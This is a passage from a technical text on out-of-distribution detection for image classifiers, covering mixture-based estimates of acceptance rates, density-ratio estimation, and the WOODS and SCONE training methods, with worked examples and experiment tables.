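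Suppose that 10% of the mixture is OOD and that the classifier accepts 87.5% of the mixture and 95% of the training distribution. The shifted acceptance rate is then $(0.875 - 0.9 \times 0.95)/0.1 = 0.20$. Like counting, this calculation needs no density ratio and no overlap between $P$ and $Q$.

Dividing by $\pi$ makes the estimate of $A$ imprecise. With $\pi = 0.1$, an error of one percentage point in $A_{\text{mix}}$ becomes an error of ten points in $A$. With 10,000 inputs from the mixture and 10,000 from $P$, the standard error of $A$ is about 0.038, the same as from a direct count on 108 inputs known to come from $Q$. The mixture contains about 1,000 inputs from $Q$, but the estimate is much less precise than a direct count on them would be, because the designer doesn't know which ones they are.

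The result is also sensitive to the OOD share. Rewriting the formula as

$$A = A_P - \frac{A_P - A_{\text{mix}}}{\pi}$$

shows that too low a value of $\pi$ makes $A$ too low, which is the unsafe direction. If the designer believes that $\pi$ is 8% when it is really 10%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 1%. If the designer believes it is 12%, the estimate rises to 32.5%. The rates do rule out some values: $A$ cannot be negative, so $\pi$ must be at least $0.075/0.95$, or about 7.9%.

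No amount of mixture data can determine $\pi$ without further assumptions. Suppose that the classifier answers 95% of $P$ and 91% of the mixture. It could be that 5% of inputs are OOD and the classifier answers 15% of those OOD inputs, or that 10% are OOD, half of them indistinguishable from ordinary inputs, and the classifier answers 55% of those OOD inputs. Both cases produce the same mixture.

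If the designer only wants to minimise shifted acceptance at a fixed false rejection rate, $\pi$ does not matter. $A_P$ is then constant, so a rule that minimises $A_{\text{mix}}$ also minimises $A$. The training method WOODS relies on this. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that minimising $A_{\text{mix}}$ is no longer a valid substitute for minimising $A$ when the budget covers all refusals, because $A_P$ can then vary.

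### When the known classes change in frequency

Subtraction also assumes that the ordinary part of the mixture still follows $P$. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, relax this assumption. They let the known classes become more or less common and add a class of outliers that was absent from training:

$$f_{\text{test}}(x) = \sum_k \rho_k\, f_k(x) + \pi\, q(x).$$

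Here $f_k$ is the density of inputs from class $k$, $\rho_k$ is that class's share of the inputs in use, and $q$ is the density of the outliers. Subtraction then needs a separate acceptance rate $A_k$ for each class, which the designer can measure on labelled data:

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{mix}} - \sum_k \rho_k A_k}{\pi}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier answers 99% of cats and 91% of dogs. The two are equally common in training, so $A_P$ is 95%. In use, 30% of the images show cats, 60% show dogs and 10% show aeroplanes, and the classifier answers 20% of the aeroplanes. It then answers 86.3% of all images. Using the old average of 95% gives a shifted acceptance rate of 8% instead of the true 20%, because the extra rejections caused by the larger share of dogs are counted as rejected aeroplanes.

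The designer still has to find the class shares. If there are regions where outliers rarely fall, each gives a linear equation in the shares. Suppose one region contains 80% of cats and 5% of dogs, another contains 5% of cats and 80% of dogs, and they hold 27% and 49.5% of the images seen in use. Solving the two equations gives shares of 30% for cats and 60% for dogs, which leaves 10% for aeroplanes, the outliers. If a tenth of the aeroplanes fall in the cats' region, the same calculation gives an OOD share of 8.8% instead of 10%.

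Guan and Tibshirani evaluate a detector by estimating its outlier detection rate, $1-A$, with a regression-based method. The method requires assumptions about how the data in use may differ from the training data. They also propose a detector, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), and prove that their proposals are consistent under suitable conditions.

BCOPS gives each input a set of possible labels. For each class $k$, it calculates a score that approximates $f_k(x)/f_{\text{test}}(x)$ and includes the label unless the score is among the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of scores for that class. If the set is empty, BCOPS treats the input as an outlier and declines to classify it. Conformal prediction sets the cut-offs, so for any sample size and any distribution, the set for an input from any given class includes the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The false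 rejection rate is therefore at most $\alpha$ in every class. BCOPS has no matching guarantee for outliers, so their detection rate has to be estimated.

An older method compares $f_k(x)$ alone with a cut-off. Guan and Tibshirani give an example with two classes in ten dimensions that are well separated in the first dimension. The older method still gives many inputs both labels because it doesn't compare the two classes. Dividing by $f_{\text{test}}$ adds that comparison and lowers the score wherever outliers are common.

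### Density ratios from a classifier

A classifier that separates a sample of $P$ from a sample of $Q$ also yields the density ratio. Let $g(x)$ be the probability it gives that $x$ came from the sample of $Q$, when the samples contain $n_P$ and $n_Q$ inputs. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier has

$$\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} = \frac{n_Q\,q(x)}{n_P\,p(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

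With 10,000 inputs from $P$ and 1,000 from $Q$, an input with $g = 0.5$ has a weight of 10, because it looks equally likely to come from either sample even though the sample from $P$ is ten times larger.

Narasimhan and colleagues train a score $s(x)$ for this purpose by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(1+e^{-s})\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log(1+e^{s})\big].$$

The averages are weighted equally, so no correction for sample size is needed. Setting the derivative with respect to $s(x)$ to zero gives $p(x) = q(x)\,e^{s(x)}$, so $w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = e^{-s(x)}$. Adding an ordinary classification loss on the labelled inputs from $P$ lets the model learn the class probabilities as well. One network can do both tasks, with a separate output for each.

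They also prove that the average error in the estimate of $p/(p+q)$, over equal parts of $P$ and $Q$, is at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the average loss over those inputs exceeds the lowest possible. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, the average error is at most 0.1. The average cost of the plug-in rule, which puts the estimates into the optimal rule, then exceeds the optimum by at most four times the combined error in the class probabilities and $p/(p+q)$.

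Small errors in this probability can still cause large errors in the weight. With samples of equal size, $g = 0.99$ corresponds to a weight of 99 and $g = 0.98$ to a weight of 49. A small error in $g$ produces an error in the weight about $(1+w)^2$ times as large, a factor of about 1.4 in the first cell of the three-cell example and 49 in the third. This is another reason to prefer the acceptance form of the constraint, which uses only the weights of answered inputs.

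### Ratios that stay bounded

The designer can avoid very large weights by dividing by the density of a mixture instead of the density of $P$. For a mixture with a share $\theta$ from $Q$, this relative ratio is

$$u(x) = \frac{q(x)}{(1-\theta)\,p(x) + \theta\,q(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{1-\theta+\theta\,w(x)},$$

and it never exceeds $1/\theta$. With $\theta = 0.1$, a weight of 1,000 becomes 9.9, and an off-support input, which has no finite weight, gets the value 10. If a classifier trains on the two samples pooled in these proportions, $u$ is simply $g/\theta$, so errors in $g$ grow by a factor of 10 and no more. The ratio $f_k/f_{\text{test}}$ in BCOPS is of the same kind and never exceeds $1/\rho_k$.

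Averaging over the mixture gives the right rate even without absolute continuity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[u\,(1-r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r].$$

Averaging $u$ over inputs from $P$ does not give the correct rates. In the three-cell example, where the classifier declines the third cell, it gives an acceptance rate of 0.409 instead of 0.4, and a rejection rate of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The error in the acceptance rate is small only because the accepted cells have low weights. A threshold on $u$ declines the same inputs as some threshold on $w$, but a rule that adds the chance of error to a multiple of $w$ needs $w$ itself. Converting $u$ back to $w$ brings back the large errors for inputs where $u$ is near its upper limit.

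Estimating $w$ is hardest when the distributions are far apart. For example, if both are normal with standard deviation 1 and their means are 0 and 10, samples of 10,000 inputs from each almost certainly do not overlap, so many different classifiers separate them perfectly. Logistic regression can then keep reducing its loss by making its boundary steeper, and the estimated weights change without limit even though it already classifies every training input correctly.

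A chain of intermediate distributions can help estimate $w$. With further normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8, neighbouring samples overlap, and $w$ is the product of the five ratios between neighbours. The designer has to produce the intermediate samples, for instance by blending pairs of inputs, and errors in the five ratios multiply. A limit on shifted acceptance often doesn't require such precision, because the classifier should decline an input whether its weight is a thousand or a million.

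### Recovering the ratio from a mixture

To estimate $w$ without a clean sample from $Q$, Narasimhan and colleagues train on a wild mixture and correct for the ordinary inputs in it:

1. Train the score $s$ to separate inputs from $P$ and inputs from the mixture, and train the class probabilities on labelled inputs from $P$.
2. Calculate $v(x) = e^{-s(x)}$, which estimates the density of the mixture divided by the density of $P$.
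3. Average $v$ over a set of "strictly inlier" inputs, whose density under $Q$ is zero. This average estimates the share of ordinary inputs in the mixture, $1-\pi$.
4. Subtract that share from $v(x)$ and divide by the estimate of $\pi$ to obtain $w(x)$.
5. Substitute the estimates into the optimal rule and search for the multiplier that meets the rejection budget. The network needs no further training for this search.

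Step 4 follows from dividing the mixture's density by $p(x)$:

$$v(x) = (1-\pi) + \pi\,w(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{v(x) - (1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

If $\pi$ is 0.1, the three cells with weights of 1/6, 1 and 6 have values of $v$ of about 0.917, 1 and 1.5. Subtracting 0.9 and multiplying by 10 recovers the weights. As with the acceptance rate, the correction multiplies errors by $1/\pi$. An estimate of $v$ that is 0.02 too low changes the first cell's weight from 0.17 to −0.03.

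The identity holds for any $P$ and $Q$, as Narasimhan and colleagues prove in Appendix C of their July 2023 preprint. They also remark there that estimating the mixture share without assumptions is hard. They compare strictly inlier inputs to the small set of trusted labels that some methods use to correct noisy labels.

### The strictly inlier assumption

Step 3 is sound if $w$ is zero on the chosen inputs, because $v$ then equals $1-\pi$. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest two ways to find such inputs. One is to pick prototypes, such as photographs that clearly show a cat or a dog. The other, which they use in their experiments, is to sample in-distribution inputs at random.

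Random inputs from $P$ do not generally have zero density under $Q$. The weights average $1-\eta$ under $P$, where $\eta$ is the off-support mass, so over random inputs

$$\mathbb{E}_P[v] = (1-\pi) + \pi(1-\eta) = 1 - \pi\eta.$$

The procedure therefore estimates the OOD share as $\pi\eta$ instead of $\pi$. If $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, $\eta = 1$ and the estimate is correct. If $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, as the weighted constraint requires, $\eta = 0$, so the estimated OOD share is zero and Step 4 divides by zero.

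In between, substituting $\pi\eta$ for $\pi$ gives the estimate

$$\hat{w}(x) = 1 + \frac{w(x)-1}{\eta}.$$

These estimates average exactly zero under $P$, whatever the true weights are, so some must be negative unless all of them are zero. The table uses the four-cell example, with $\eta = 0.4$ and $\pi = 0.1$, and takes the first cell as the prototypes:

| | True value | Estimate from random inputs | Estimate from prototypes |
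|---|---|---|---|
| OOD share | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.083 |
| Weight of first cell | 0.17 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Weight of second cell | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| Weight of third cell | 4 | 8.5 | 4.6 |

For a classifier that accepts inputs in the first two cells, the random choice gives a weighted acceptance rate of −0.85, which satisfies every limit. Using prototypes gives much better results, although the first cell's weight is not quite zero.

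The error does less harm to the plug-in rule than to the constraint. As long as the estimated OOD share is positive, $\hat{w}$ increases with $w$ and so ranks inputs correctly, and a threshold chosen afterwards can correct for the shift. The balance between uncertainty and the density ratio does change, because the rule effectively uses $k/\eta$ as its multiplier. When $\eta$ is close to zero, sampling error can make the estimated OOD share slightly negative, which reverses the ranking and gives the lowest weights to the inputs most typical of $Q$.

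### The experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues

Narasimhan and colleagues compared rejection rules by the area under the risk-coverage curve. For each share of inputs that the classifier declines, they calculated

$$\frac{0.25 \times \text{wrong labels on ordinary inputs} + 0.75 \times \text{answered OOD inputs}}{\text{all answered inputs}}$$

and took the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Half of the test images were OOD. One group of plug-in rules, which they call black-box rules, trained only on ordinary images and used existing OOD scores in place of the density ratio. Another, the loss-based rule, learned the ratio from a wild mixture with the correction above.

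The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The residual score, which both SIRC and the black-box rule use here, is an existing OOD score based on the network's internal features. For the last three columns, the outliers in the wild mixture were random images, photographs from the OpenImages collection, or images from the same source as the test outliers:

| Test outliers | Confidence | SIRC | Black-box rule | Loss-based, random images | Loss-based, OpenImages | Loss-based, same source |
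|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| Scenes, resized | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.218 |

Ratios learned from outliers unlike those in the test set helped in some cases and hurt in others. On house numbers, both versions were worse than SIRC and the black-box rule, and the version trained with OpenImages was also worse than confidence alone. On resized scenes, both were far better than any rule trained without outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the failures to poor ratio estimates when training and test outliers differ. The last column differs in more than whether the outliers match, because only 10% of its wild mixture was OOD, compared with 90% in the two columns before it.

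The wild mixture also helped with a covariate shift, in which the test outliers were corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. The loss-based rule trained on random images scored 0.185, compared with 0.343 for the best black-box rule and 0.359 for confidence.

On ImageNet, where none of the rules trained with outliers, the black-box rule's performance depended on the score it used. With the residual score, it had the lowest area on five of eight test sets and lost to SIRC with the same score on the other three. On ImageNet-O, a set of difficult outliers, its area was 0.378, compared with 0.325 for plain confidence. With a score based on the $L_1$ norm of the features, the rule was worse than plain confidence on all eight sets. On photographs of faces, for example, its area was 0.337, compared with 0.241 for plain confidence and 0.248 for SIRC with the same $L_1$ score.

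The plug-in rule treats a score's numerical value as a density ratio and adds a multiple of its inverse to the chance of error. A score that ranks images reasonably well can still have the wrong scale for this. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules often perform worse than SIRC when the ratio estimates are inaccurate.

Older methods were also competitive on some datasets. ODIN scored 0.218 on house numbers and 0.217 on OpenImages photographs, slightly better than the 0.221 and 0.225 of the loss-based rule trained on matching outliers. Such small differences may not be reliable, because the table with the ODIN results gives different figures for the black-box rules from those in the main results. The preprint also reported 0.461 for the residual rule on textures, while the published version reports 0.264.

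Better OOD detection did not always mean a lower area under the risk-coverage curve. In the preprint, an earlier method that rejects on its estimated density ratio alone separated scenes from CIFAR-100 better than the loss-based rule, with an AUROC of 90.5% against 86.0%. But its area was slightly higher, at 0.246 against 0.243. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that such methods ignore whether the classifier is likely to label an ordinary image correctly.

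None of these experiments tests a limit on shifted acceptance. The area averages over all rejection rates and combines two kinds of error, so a rule with a low area may still accept too many inputs from $Q$ at the setting a designer chooses. The experiments also do not compare the estimated weights with the true ones.

### What a classifier's scores measure

*Position*, a 2025 position paper, argues that scores from classifiers trained only on in-distribution data are unsuited in principle to OOD detection. Confidence measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and an input can be hard to classify without being OOD. Feature distances have a similar defect, because an input can be far from the training features without being OOD, or be OOD but close to them. For example, an aeroplane may happen to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

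The loss from using such features can be large even when the images themselves are easy to tell apart. Suppose a cat–dog network reduces each image to one of two feature values, and 90% of cats and dogs and 40% of aeroplanes have the first value. To answer at most 5% of aeroplanes, a rule that uses only this feature must decline every image with the second value and seven eighths of those with the first. Its false rejection rate is about 89%. A rule that uses the pixels might decline every aeroplane and no cats or dogs.

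Density ratios of features are still valid for measuring a rate. If a rule depends only on the features, the ratio of the two feature distributions (0.44 and 6 in this example) gives the rule's exact acceptance rate under the shifted distribution. The two kinds of image need not overlap, as long as their features do. Using features instead of whole images loses information, which makes the rule worse but does not bias the measured rate.

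*Position* argues that larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on outliers do not remove the mismatch. The results above support a narrower conclusion about training on outliers. A network that learns to separate $P$ from a sample of $Q$ does estimate the relevant ratio for that $Q$, and the loss-based rule beat confidence on every test set when the training outliers matched the test outliers. But its results on house numbers after training on other outliers show that such training can help little with a different $Q$.

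### Why the limit can appear to hold when it does not

Even with a sample from the right $Q$, estimated weights introduce a further bias. The rule answers inputs whose estimated weights are low, and some of those estimates are low only by chance. The weighted acceptance rate then differs from the true rate by

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat{w}-w)(1-r)\big],$$

which tends to be negative, because the rule favours inputs with $\hat{w}$ below $w$. Random errors that would cancel over all inputs do not cancel over the answered ones.

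For example, suppose $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, so every true weight is 1, and it is spread equally over 1,000 cells. A designer who knows the shares under $P$ but not under $Q$ draws 5,000 inputs from $Q$ and estimates each cell's weight from its count. A cell has 5 inputs on average, but about one cell in eight has at most 2 by chance. With a 5% limit on shifted acceptance, the designer has the classifier answer only inputs in those cells. The estimated shifted acceptance rate is 4.0%, but the true rate is 12.5%.

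Counting over the same 5,000 inputs gives the same misleading 4.0%, because those inputs also produced the rule. New inputs from $P$ don't help if the designer keeps the old weights, since the errors are in the weights. The designer needs new inputs from $Q$. On a fresh sample of 1,000, the classifier would answer about 125, and the violation would be obvious.

The designer can therefore split the sample from $Q$ before starting, estimate the weights on one part and count answers on the other. The second part can also be used to choose the multiplier $k$, provided that the weights stay fixed. The rules for different $k$ are nested, so the argument from the weighted conformal methods applies, and the margin for 1,000 inputs is still 0.039. To meet a 5% limit this way, the designer must choose a rule that answers at most 1.1% of the second part.

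Splitting the data leaves less for each task, and the second part is no longer independent if the designer revises the weights after a failed check. Allowing in advance for 20 unrelated rules increases the margin to 0.055, which is more than the 5% limit itself. With a wild mixture, the designer needs a fresh sample of the mixture instead. Subtraction makes this check less precise, and any error in $\pi$ also affects it.

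Fitting a second set of weights to the new data is a weaker check than counting. It guards against chance errors that the two sets don't share, but two networks of the same design can make the same systematic error. If both mistake a certain type of aeroplane for a bird that is common in $P$, both give it a low weight, and the weighted constraint appears to hold with either set. A count on fresh inputs from $Q$ includes those aeroplanes at their true frequency.

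## Enforcing the constraint while training a neural network

Post-processing leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a rejection rule. A designer can instead include the limit in training, so that the network learns features that separate $P$ from $Q$. The earlier cat–dog network had only two feature values, so a rule based on them had to reject most cats and dogs along with the aeroplanes. Training with some aeroplanes could change those features.

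### Why a rate needs a smooth substitute

Suppose that a network with parameters $\theta$ computes a score $s_\theta(x)$, and the classifier answers when the score is above zero. On $m$ inputs from $Q$, its acceptance rate is

$$\hat{A}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[s_\theta(x_i) > 0\big].$$

Gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$ in small steps, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A small change in $\theta$ usually moves no score across zero, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a score crosses zero, the rate jumps by $1/m$. The same happens with weighted inputs from $P$, except that the jumps differ in size. The gradient therefore gives no direction for changing the parameters in either case.

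The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smoother function of the score. Two common choices are the sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the hinge, $\max(0, 1+s)$, which is never below the count. Either can differ a good deal from the true rate, as two sets of 1,000 scores show:

| Scores | True rate | Sigmoid average | Hinge average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 3 and 950 at −1 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
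| 100 just above 0 and 900 far below | 10% | 5% | 10% |

With a 5% limit, the first classifier is acceptable, but it exceeds the limit under both substitutes. The second classifier exceeds the limit, but its sigmoid average is only about 5%. The sigmoid is at least one half for every answered input, so the true rate can be up to twice the sigmoid average.

### The proxy-Lagrangian method

Cotter and colleagues use the differentiable substitute for the rate only when adjusting the network's parameters, because that step requires a gradient. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier requires only the rate's value, which the designer can get by counting.

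For a single limit $\delta$ on shifted acceptance, let $C(\theta)$ be the average cost and $\tilde{A}(\theta)$ the hinge version of the acceptance rate. The method gives the cost a weight $\lambda_0$ and the constraint a weight $\lambda_1$, which add up to 1, and alternates between two steps:

1. Change $\theta$ to reduce $\lambda_0\,C(\theta) + \lambda_1\big(\tilde{A}(\theta) - \delta\big)$.
2. Change the weights to increase $\lambda_1\big(\hat{A}(\theta) - \delta\big)$, which uses the true count.

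The second step shifts weight from the cost to the constraint while the true acceptance rate is above $\delta$, and shifts it back once the rate falls below $\delta$. If this step also used the hinge, the acceptance rate of the first classifier in the table would appear to be 20%, and training would keep tightening the classifier unnecessarily.

With neural networks, the alternation may never settle on one solution. Cotter and colleagues therefore keep the models from all $T$ rounds and choose one at random for each input, with probability proportional to its $\lambda_0$. They prove that the mixture's average true acceptance rate exceeds $\delta$ by at most a small error, and that its average loss is close to that of the best model that meets the limit under the hinge. The hinge version is stricter than the limit on the true rate, so a model that meets only the true limit could have a lower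 loss.

A linear program finds the best probability of using each stored model. With $m$ constraints, it has an optimal solution that uses at most $m+1$ of them, so the classifier doesn't have to keep thousands of models, which would be impractical. Suppose one model accepts 2% of $Q$ at an average cost of 0.14, and another accepts 12% at a cost of 0.10. For a 5% limit, the classifier should use the second model 30% of the time, so that it accepts exactly 5% of $Q$ at an average cost of 0.128.

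The best rule derived earlier randomises only on tied inputs, whereas this one switches between whole models, so the same image may get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. A designer who deploys a single model drawn at random has a 30% chance of getting one that accepts 12% of $Q$. Cotter and colleagues also test methods that return a single model, but these methods have no guarantee.

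The guarantee for the mixture also assumes either that each round finds nearly the best parameters, which nobody can ensure for a neural network, or that the cost and the substitute are convex in the parameters. It covers only the rejection rate on the training data. Training steps become noisier if the designer weights inputs from $P$ instead of using a sample from $Q$. For the road camera, night images make up 40% of $Q$, but a batch of 128 training images contains fewer than three of them on average, and about one batch in 13 contains none.

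### WOODS: training on a wild mixture

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced WOODS for designers who have labelled inputs from $P$ and a wild mixture, but no clean sample from $Q$. The problem they want to solve is

$$\min_{h,r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[r] \le b \ \text{ and } \ P\big(h(x) \ne y\big) \le \tau.$$

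The training problem is the Neyman–Pearson form with an added limit $\tau$ on the classification error, which prevents the network from losing accuracy as it learns to detect OOD inputs. Because the objective cannot be measured, training minimises the acceptance rate on the mixture instead.

The two problems have the same solutions if the limit on false rejections is tight. With $F(r)$ for the false rejection rate, the earlier formula for acceptance on the mixture becomes

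$$A_{\text{mix}}(r) = (1-\pi)\big(1 - F(r)\big) + \pi A(r).$$

Let $r^*$ have the lowest shifted acceptance rate, $A^*$, of all rules within the limits, and suppose that $F(r^*) = b$. Any other rule within the limits has $F(r) \le b$ and $A(r) \ge A^*$, and therefore

$$A_{\text{mix}}(r) \ge (1-\pi)(1-b) + \pi A^* = A_{\text{mix}}(r^*).$$

So $r^*$ also minimises acceptance on the mixture. Conversely, a rule that reaches this minimum must have $A(r) = A^*$, because otherwise the inequality would be strict. Subtracting the two sides shows how much an imperfect solution loses:

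$$A(r) - A^* = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[A_{\text{mix}}(r) - A_{\text{mix}}(r^*) + (1-\pi)\big(F(r) - b\big)\Big].$$

The corresponding lemma in their appendix has $A^*$ in the bracket where $A_{\text{mix}}(r^*)$ belongs, but their proof leads to this equation.

The argument can fail when a rule's false rejection rate is below the limit $b$. Suppose that $\pi = 0.1$, $b = 5\%$ and only two rules are available. One has a false rejection rate of 1% and accepts 10% of $Q$, and the other has a false rejection rate of 5% and accepts 20% of $Q$. The first is better on both counts, but it accepts 90.1% of the mixture and the second only 87.5%, so minimising acceptance on the mixture selects the second. This happens because most of the mixture is ordinary, so rejecting ordinary inputs also lowers the objective. With a continuous score, the designer can usually avoid this by moving the first rule's threshold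 until its false rejection rate is 5%.

WOODS minimises the shifted acceptance rate but sets no upper limit on it. To impose a limit $\delta$ on that rate using only the mixture, the designer would have to require $A_{\text{mix}} \le (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\delta$, a bound that depends on $\pi$.

### The energy score and the augmented Lagrangian

WOODS bases its rejection rule on the energy of an input,

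$$E_\theta(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)},$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the network's raw output for class $j$. The classifier answers when the energy is at most zero. For a cat–dog network, raw outputs of 5 and 1 give an energy of about −5.0, and outputs of −3 and −7 give about 3.0. The confidence is 98% in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the outputs, but the classifier declines the second image.

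The sigmoid replaces both counts. With a learned slope $a > 0$, the network minimises the average of $\sigma(-aE_\theta)$ over the mixture while keeping the average of $\sigma(aE_\theta)$ over ordinary inputs at or below $b$. Katz-Samuels and colleagues print the opposite signs, which are correct only if their learned slope is negative. The sigmoid suits the proof above because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, so the smooth acceptance and rejection rates still add up to 1.

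The augmented Lagrangian method turns each constraint into a term of the loss. If $u$ is the amount by which a constraint exceeds its limit, $v$ its multiplier and $\beta$ a penalty strength, the term is

$$\psi_\beta(u,v) = \begin{cases} uv + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \beta u + v \ge 0, \\ -\dfrac{v^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first case, the constraint's gradient has a weight of $v + \beta u$. With $v = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, an excess of 0.03 gives a weight of 1.3. If the constraint holds with 0.2 to spare, the second case applies and the constraint has no effect on the parameters. Training then proceeds as follows:

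1. Start from a network that can already classify inputs from $P$.
2. Draw 128 ordinary inputs and 128 from the mixture, and take a gradient step on the mixture objective plus the two constraint terms. Repeat this for a whole epoch.
3. Update the multipliers by gradient ascent, which raises the multiplier of any violated constraint.
4. If a constraint exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, multiply its $\beta$ by a factor such as 1.1 or 1.5. Return to step 2.

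Unlike the proxy-Lagrangian method, WOODS also uses the smooth rate to adjust the multipliers, so it limits the sigmoid average rather than the number of rejected inputs.

For two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the smooth problem is close to the best one. With $n$ ordinary inputs and $m$ from the mixture, smooth false rejections exceed $b$ by at most a constant times $\epsilon_n$, and smooth shifted acceptance exceeds its optimum by at most a constant times $(\epsilon_n + \epsilon_m)/\pi$. The quantity $\epsilon_k$ shrinks with the sample size $k$ but grows with the network's ability to fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, which makes both bounds uninformative. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that weight decay, a low learning rate and learning both tasks together limit the network enough.

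### What the WOODS experiments measured

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the CIFAR training photographs as labelled data and the other half as the ordinary part of the mixture. In their main tests, 10% of the mixture was OOD. The table gives the share of OOD test images that a CIFAR-100 network accepted at a 5% false rejection rate. The OOD images in the mixture came from a collection of random images in one column and from the same source as the OOD test images in the last.

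| Test images | Energy, no outliers | Feature distance, no outliers | WOODS, random images | WOODS, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Scenes, resized | 79.5% | 21.2% | 59.3% | 0.4% |
| Scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 0.9% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 39.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Places | 80.6% | 88.8% | 64.2% | 37.9% |
| Average | 72.1% | 59.6% | 54.3% | 11.5% |

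These scores date from 2022 and are a poor guide to current detectors, but comparing the last two columns is still useful. A network trained with house numbers as outliers accepts one house number in 200, while a network trained with random images accepts more than two thirds of them. On three of the five sources, an older method that uses distances between features and trains without outliers did better than WOODS trained on outliers from a different source. The scores in the last column also benefited from 100 epochs of training instead of 50.

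When the training outliers matched the test outliers, WOODS improved on Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on every input in the outlier set. Outlier Exposure accepted 18.9% of outliers on average. It also treats the ordinary images in a mixture as outliers, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 71.7%, compared with 74.8% for WOODS and 76.0% for the original network. The advantage of WOODS depended on the mixture containing ordinary images as well as outliers. When random images were the outliers in both training and testing and made up 5% of the mixture, WOODS accepted 62% of them and Outlier Exposure accepted 75%. When the mixture contained only outliers, WOODS accepted 46% and Outlier Exposure accepted 44%.

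Two design choices make these results less realistic than the setting they model. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the training settings using clean OOD images, which a designer with only a mixture would not have, although an appendix describes how to choose the settings from the mixture. They also reset the threshold after training to give a false rejection rate of 5%, so the scores don't show whether the trained rule met its own limit.

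They plotted the constraint during training and report that its excess fell to zero within a tolerance of 0.05. But the limit was also 0.05, so a sigmoid average of 10% would pass this check, and the actual false rejection rate could then be as high as 20%.

### Keeping familiar classes that look different

A wild mixture may also contain familiar classes whose appearance has changed, such as cars in snow. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) models the mixture as three parts: ordinary inputs, known classes after a covariate shift, and new classes. WOODS trains the classifier to decline everything in the mixture that differs from $P$. If half the mixture is noisy photographs of known classes and a tenth is new classes, then five sixths of what WOODS treats as $Q$ are images the designer wants the classifier to answer.

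SCONE changes one constraint by requiring most ordinary inputs to have an energy below some negative number $\eta$ rather than below zero. The classifier still rejects only inputs with energy above zero, so slightly altered inputs can have somewhat higher energy than ordinary ones without being rejected.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with raw outputs $f/2$ and $-f/2$. They assume that every ordinary input meets both constraints, that each altered input lies within a distance $d$ of an ordinary input of the same class, and that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The energy of an ordinary input satisfies

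$$E = -\log\big(e^{f/2} + e^{-f/2}\big) \ge -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|f|.$$

If $E < \eta$ and $\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}Ld$, then $|f|$ exceeds $Ld$. Moving a distance $d$ cannot change the sign of $f$, so the altered input gets the right label. With $L = 2$ and $d = 1$, any $\eta$ below about −1.69 satisfies the second condition. However, outputs of this form give every input an energy of at most $-\log 2$, so the classifier in the proof never declines anything. The result explains better labels on altered inputs but not the detection of new classes.

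In experiments, the margin traded one for the other. The network trained on CIFAR-10, with noisy CIFAR-10 photographs as half of the mixture and house numbers as a tenth:

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on noisy photographs | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

Before any training on the mixture, the network labelled 75.1% of the noisy photographs correctly, so WOODS lowered its accuracy considerably and SCONE raised it. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed near 95% throughout. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44% to 65%, but the network accepted 27% of the OOD photographs instead of 11%. A designer with a 5% limit on house numbers could not use a margin of −10 without also tolerating more false rejections. The accuracy figures include noisy photographs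 that the classifier would have declined, so they do not show how many it would answer.

### Finding a new category while the old ones shift

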